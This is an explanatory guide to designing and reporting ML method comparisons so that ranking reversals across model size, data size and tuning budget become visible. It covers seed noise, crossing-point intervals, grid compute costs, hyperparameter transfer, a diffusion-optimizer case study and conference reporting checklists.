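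Researchers can measure the noise between runs at a smaller model size. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) ran each of its four designs with three seeds in one small setting. The proposed design beat the standard one by 0.050 nats and the closest competitor by 0.015, and both differences were significant even with so few runs. Using that noise estimate for a larger model assumes that results vary no more between seeds there, which a single large run can't confirm.

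Researchers can also take an estimate of the variation between seeds from similar work. *SPICE* (2026), a study of training one model across many machines, used a single seed per configuration so that more computation could go to tuning. It cites standard deviations between seeds of up to 0.011 nats in a related study and rounds its own losses to two decimal places. If the standard deviation in its own runs were 0.011 nats, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.03 nats before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using the computation for tuning is often sensible, since poor tuning can worsen a method's loss by much more than that.

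Researchers with just one finished model from each method can still find out precisely which model is better by using more test questions, comparing answers question by question and averaging repeated answers. Wang also averaged two models' results over five consecutive copies saved during training, which raised the difference between them on a programming test from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Such testing is enough to choose between the two models, but it can't show whether one method's advantage would reappear with a new seed and new data, which someone choosing a method for the next training run needs to know.

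## How should a comparison be designed so that a reversal would show?

An experiment can show a ranking reversal only if it tests conditions on both sides of the point where the ranking changes. Both methods also need good settings under each condition, and the final runs need enough repeats to distinguish the gap between the methods from noise. This can turn a simple comparison into hundreds of runs, so a good design reduces computation where that least weakens the comparison.

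### A procedure

1. State the range of model sizes, data sizes and tuning budgets that the claim should cover, and choose the measure that decides the winner. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, notes that an optimizer may need fewer training tokens but more time per step, so the winner can depend on this choice.
2. Decide which hyperparameters to study, which to tune and which to hold constant. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* calls these scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters. Here the researcher studies the method, model size and amount of data, and tunes settings such as the learning rate. Anything held constant, such as batch size, becomes a condition of the claim.
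3. Choose sizes that differ by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 million examples. Going from 1 to 2 million usually matters far more than going from 7 to 8 million. Two sizes can reveal a reversal, but it takes at least three to see whether the gap changes steadily. Each combination of model size and data size is a cell of the grid.
4. In every cell, tune each method separately with the same number of random trials and keep the configuration with the lowest validation loss. If one of its values lies at the edge of the range searched, widen the range and search again. Random trials also allow an estimate of which method would have won with a smaller tuning budget.
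5. Retrain the chosen configurations with fresh seeds, in matched pairs, and score them on the test set. Leave out the winning trial's own score, which is partly luck.
6. Plot the gap between the methods against data size, with one curve per model size and an interval at every point.
7. If the gap changes sign, estimate the crossing point and its uncertainty.

Researchers often run a small pilot and then adjust the design. The test plan in *Coupled Scaling* (2026) requires them to record every adjustment before the main data collection starts. Without that record, readers can't tell whether a researcher kept adding sizes until a reversal appeared.

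### Estimating the crossing point

Suppose the final runs at one model size give these gaps, in nats. The numbers are invented.

| Data size | A − B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.045 | 0.010 |
| 2 | −0.020 | 0.010 |
| 4 | +0.015 | 0.010 |
| 8 | +0.038 | 0.010 |

A leads at size 1 and B leads at size 8, each by about four standard errors, so the ranking reverses. A straight line fitted to B's lead over A against the logarithm of data size rises by 0.028 per doubling and crosses zero at a data size of about 3.0. The 95% interval for the crossing point runs from 2.4 to 3.9 and contains every data size at which the fitted lead differs from zero by no more than 1.96 times its standard error.

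If all four gaps were a quarter as large, with the same errors, the line could be flat and the interval would include every data size. The experiment would then not establish whether the ranking reverses. *Coupled Scaling* applies a similar rule to scaling exponents. It counts a reversal only if two differences have opposite signs after allowing for their joint uncertainty, and leaves the comparison unclassified if the intervals are too wide.

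The interval from 2.4 to 3.9 assumes that the line is straight and covers only variation between the final runs. It leaves out variation from the hyperparameter search, since all repeats in a cell use the same configuration. Repeating the whole search in the cell that needs the least compute shows roughly how much that adds. At the least, researchers should state what an interval leaves out. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, computes its intervals by resampling the test configurations 10,000 times and states that they don't include uncertainty from training seeds or from fitting the curves.

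Intervals for fitted curves can be far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues, who recommended the Chinchilla ratio, reported an interval about 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a reanalysis that recovered the data points from the published figure. It also estimated the exponent at about 0.5, but found an interval about 0.045 wide. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model size varies by less than 1% across the narrower interval and by 36% across the wider one.

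### A grid that found a reversal

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) compared two methods that learn from captioned images. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and MaMMUT also learns to write captions. The team used a grid of 15 model configurations and 11 data sizes, from 1.28 million to about 3 billion training samples, and searched over batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run.

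CLIP made fewer errors at low compute and MaMMUT at high compute, so a comparison at any single level of compute would have shown only one winner. The curves crossed between 10^19 and 10^20 operations on all three training collections, and the same trend appeared in image classification, retrieval and segmentation.

The team fitted curves to the cheaper runs and checked them on more expensive ones. It also forecast the accuracy of much larger models trained on 12.8 billion samples:

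| Method | Forecast accuracy (95% interval) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% (78.8 to 80.4) | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT | 82.0% (81.5 to 82.6) | 80.3% |

MaMMUT won, but by 1.1 points instead of the forecast 2.4, and its accuracy fell below the forecast interval. One likely reason is that both large models saw each image about nine times, while the forecasts assumed little repetition. The CLIP result also came from a different group. The grid had only one final run per combination, so agreement between training collections is better evidence for the crossing than the width of the intervals.

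Nezhurina and colleagues also ran a version with a constant learning rate, which used 98% less compute and showed the same trend. With a constant rate, copies of the model saved during a run can stand in for separate runs on less data, so each model size needed only one run. The results of this version apply only to models trained without the usual final drop in learning rate.

### What a full grid costs

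Consider a comparison of two methods at three model sizes (1, 2 and 4) and four data sizes (1, 2, 4 and 8). With 32 tuning trials and 5 repeats for each method in each of the 12 cells, it takes 2 × 12 × 37 = 888 runs. If cost is proportional to model size times data size, one run costs:

| Model size | Data 1 | Data 2 | Data 4 | Data 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
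| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

These amounts add up to 105 units, so the whole experiment takes 2 × 37 × 105 = 7,770 units. The largest cell alone takes 2,368 units, or 30%. The repeats take only 1,050 units in total, so most of the possible savings are in tuning the largest cells.

A plan that uses less compute runs the full 32 trials only in the six cells that need 4 units or less per run. From how the best settings in those cells change with model size and data size, the researcher predicts good settings for the other six cells. Each of those gets five trials per method: one with the predicted settings, two with only the learning rate doubled or halved, and two with only the weight decay doubled or halved.

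| Part of the experiment | Full search everywhere | Short checks in the six expensive cells |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, six cheap cells | 1,088 | 1,088 |
| Tuning, six expensive cells | 5,632 | 880 |
| Five repeats in every cell | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Total | 7,770 | 3,018 |

Total compute falls to 39% of the original. If a doubled or halved value performs best, the search should continue in that direction, with each extra trial using up to 32 units.

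The main risk is that the predicted settings suit one method better than the other. Suppose B's true lead in the largest cell is 0.010 nats, but the settings predicted for B raise its loss by 0.020 nats while A's are ideal. A then appears to lead by 0.010 nats, which hides a real reversal. An error in the other direction could create a false reversal. Extra seeds would not reveal either error. The five trials would also miss an improvement that requires changing learning rate and weight decay together, or changing a setting they didn't vary.

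A reasonable safeguard is to run the full search for both methods in one of the cells that take 16 units of compute per run. That adds 864 units and brings the total to half that of the full grid. If the gap between the methods in that cell changes by more than its margin of error, the other compute-heavy cells need more tuning too. Checking only one method, as Wen and colleagues did with AdamW at their largest model size, isn't enough.

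Substitutes that take less compute than a full run need the same kind of check for every method. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) tested ways to predict the performance of recommendation models from versions that take less compute to train, and the best way was different for each of the four architectures. Halving the data worked well on a collection of about 10 billion examples but less reliably on a smaller one.

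Researchers can also move some repeats to cells that need less compute. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that several small models can sometimes give a better scaling-law estimate than one large model, because results vary between seeds. In the example, five pairs of runs in the largest cell use as much compute as 160 pairs in the smallest. But the largest cell still needs some repeats, because precise results at small sizes can't show whether the trend bends at larger ones.

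### Tuning afresh or transferring settings

Many researchers go further and don't tune large models at all. They tune a small model and calculate the large model's settings with a published rule. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, separates this from native tuning, in which each method gets a comparable search under the condition being tested. The two approaches can produce different winners. In this invented example, the numbers are losses in the largest cell:

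| Settings | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned afresh in that cell | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| Transferred from the smallest cell | 2.91 | 2.93 |

Tuning each method afresh at a given size shows which can reach the lower loss if the user is able to search at that size. Comparing the methods with transferred settings shows which works better for someone who can tune only a small model and then follows the transfer rule, which is usually the practical question for the most expensive training runs.

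In the example, B can reach the lower loss but has the worse rule. The transferred results don't show that B scales badly, because a better rule might fix the problem, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon.

A comparison of transferred settings should use the best published transfer rule for each method, and the researcher should choose the rules before seeing results from large models. Trying several rules and keeping the best one is a form of tuning and should count toward the tuning budget. If the budget allows, tuning both methods afresh in one compute-heavy cell shows how much of the gap between them is due to the rules.

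### An example protocol: optimizers for diffusion models

Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*, compared seven optimizers on four tasks. Each task had its own dataset, form of diffusion and model, with 17 to 137 million parameters. They tuned every optimizer with 100 trials on two of the tasks and 50 on the other two, using a search that chose new settings based on earlier trials and stopped poor trials early. The trials lasted a fifth as long as the final runs. They then retrained each optimizer's best configuration at full length with three seeds and compared it with AdamW seed by seed.

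These are the average results for four of the optimizers. Lower is better in every column. MARS-M combines the gradient correction of MARS with Muon's update.

| Optimizer | Wikipedia text (bits per character) | Molecules (perplexity) | News text (perplexity) | Faces (Fréchet inception distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.815 | 2.072 | 68.2 | 6.9 |
| Muon | 1.813 | 2.069 | 61.6 | 8.6 |
| Soap | 1.807 | 2.066 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
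| MARS-M | 1.807 | 2.076 | 62.2 | 6.3 |

The protocol has several strengths. All optimizers got the same number of trials on a given task, and the final scores came from new runs. The team reported the result at the end of each run instead of the best result along the way, and gave the total compute, about 1,400 GPU-hours. It also widened many of the search ranges whose best value lay at the edge.

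The paper lists ten chosen values that were still at the edge of their search ranges, and some of them affect the conclusions. On faces, MARS-M's lead over AdamW was too small to be reliable, but three of MARS-M's values were at an edge, so it might do better with more tuning. On news text, AdamW's rate for averaging squared gradients was at the top of its range. Testing higher values would make Muon's lead more convincing, although a gap of 6.6 in perplexity is large.

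Tuning on short runs saved most of the compute, since 100 trials at a fifth of the full length used no more than 20 full runs would. Including the three final runs, each optimizer therefore needed the equivalent of about 23 full runs instead of 103 on the two tasks with 100 trials, and about 13 instead of 53 on the two with 50. But the best settings for a short run may be wrong for a long one. On the Wikipedia text, the matrix-based optimizers led only for roughly the first 6,000 of 30,000 steps, and the tuning runs were also 6,000 steps long. The experiment can't show whether their advantage fades with longer training or their settings suited only short runs.

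The failure was more serious for the optimizer Lion. The settings chosen for it on news text worked until step 15,000 of the final runs, when the training objective changed, and then two of the three runs diverged. The tuning runs lasted only 6,000 steps, so they couldn't test what happens that late. A better compromise would be to train each optimizer's five best configurations once at full length and choose among them. On the news text, this would raise the compute per optimizer from about 13 full runs to 18.

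Bolatov and colleagues also used too lenient a statistical threshold, counting a difference as real if it exceeded twice its standard error. With only three pairs of runs, two equally good optimizers would differ by that much about 18% of the time. Muon's lead over AdamW on molecules was 2.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.14. Its lead on news text was 26 standard errors and remains significant after correction for all 24 comparisons with AdamW.

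The paper concludes that the best optimizer changes with the form of diffusion. But the dataset and model changed too, so any of the three could be the cause. Training two forms of diffusion on the same two datasets, with the same model, would separate the effects. The benchmark also used only one model size and one batch size for each task, so it can't show whether its rankings reverse when either changes. The news-text runs had only 3% as many steps as the published ones, and the paper treats the resulting ranking as provisional.

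The ranking also depended on the measure. On faces, the seven optimizers' losses differed by only 1.8%, while their image-quality scores ranged from 6.3 to 15.3 and gave a different ranking. On molecules, the optimizer with the worst perplexity produced the best samples by a standard measure. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing such results could choose which optimizer ranked first.

### What to report

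For each method and cell, readers need to know:

- the range searched for every hyperparameter, and whether any chosen value was at an edge
- the number of trials, including failed ones, and the length of the tuning runs
- the rule for choosing a configuration and the data it used
- the chosen settings
- the score of every final run, and what varied between runs
- the compute spent on tuning and on final runs

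Publishing the score of every trial is better still. With random search, readers can then work out which method would have won with fewer trials. *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics* (2026) found that hyperparameters could reverse the ranking of language models, and it recommends reporting how performance varies across configurations.

Conferences already ask for much of this information. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. It asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters, which sources of variation the error bars cover and how much compute each experiment used. It also asks whether the project needed more compute than the paper reports, for example for failed experiments. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of compute that error bars would require.

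ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to several language-processing conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors for the total compute, the details of the hyperparameter search and the data used to choose the settings. Authors must also make clear whether a score is a maximum, an average or a single run. Since 2025, EMNLP has published the completed checklists with its papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). IJCAI's *Reproducibility* guidance is more specific about tuning. To get the best of its three reproducibility grades, a paper should give the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing between them. However, authors don't have to submit IJCAI's form.

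None of these checklists requires equal tuning for the methods compared or a test at a second model or data size. NeurIPS does ask that claims reflect how far the results are likely to generalize. But researchers could answer every question honestly and still compare a heavily tuned new method with a barely tuned old one at a single model and data size.

### Two objections

Researchers who lack the compute for even the reduced grid can test only the corners, meaning the smallest and largest model, each with the least and the most data. In the example, a full search in the three corners that need the least compute and a short check in the fourth would take 1,602 units. That is 21% of the full grid and only about two thirds of what a fully tuned comparison in the largest cell alone would take. Testing the corners can reveal a reversal, but it locates the crossing point only within an eightfold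 range of data sizes and can miss a method that wins only in the middle.

Xu suggests a similar design for optimizers, with two model sizes that differ by at least a factor of four, two data-to-model ratios and two batch sizes. Researchers would tune each kind of optimizer under one central condition and then test how well the settings transfer to the others. If even this takes too much compute, a comparison under a single combination of size, ratio and batch size is still useful, provided the claim is limited to that combination.

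A grid of settings is useful in a published comparison because readers have different amounts of data and computing, and a reader's own setting may change as more data arrive. Users who care only about the setting they will use should compare the methods there if they can, and they don't need a grid to make that choice.

A user who cares only about the largest cell in the example can add one cell with half the data to see whether the gap between the methods grows or shrinks as data is added. A short check and five repeats for each method would add 320 units to the 2,368 already used, or 14%. If B's lead is larger with the full data than with half, more data will probably increase it further. If it is smaller, A may soon overtake B, and the user should compare them again before the next large run.

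### Wording the claim

A claim should include the conditions that could change the winner. "MaMMUT scales better than CLIP" and "Muon beats AdamW on diffusion models" both leave them out. More precise versions would be:

- On three collections of 1.4 billion image-caption pairs, with batch size, learning rate and warm-up tuned for each run, CLIP made fewer errors below 10^19 operations and MaMMUT made fewer above 10^20.
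- On news text, with a 137-million-parameter diffusion model, one batch size and 30,000 training steps, Muon reached a perplexity of 61.6 and AdamW 68.2. These are averages over three seeds, after 50 short tuning trials per optimizer.

A report of the invented example with four data sizes could read: "With 32 tuning trials per method at each data size, A had the lower loss at size 1 and B at size 8. We estimate that their losses cross at size 3.0 (95% interval 2.4 to 3.9, not including variation between hyperparameter searches)."

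When an experiment shows no reversal, researchers should state how large a reversal it could have missed. They could write, for example, "A had the lower average loss in all 12 cells. Its lead in the largest cell was 0.012 nats (95% interval −0.004 to 0.028), so B could be ahead there by up to 0.004. We did not test larger models or more data."
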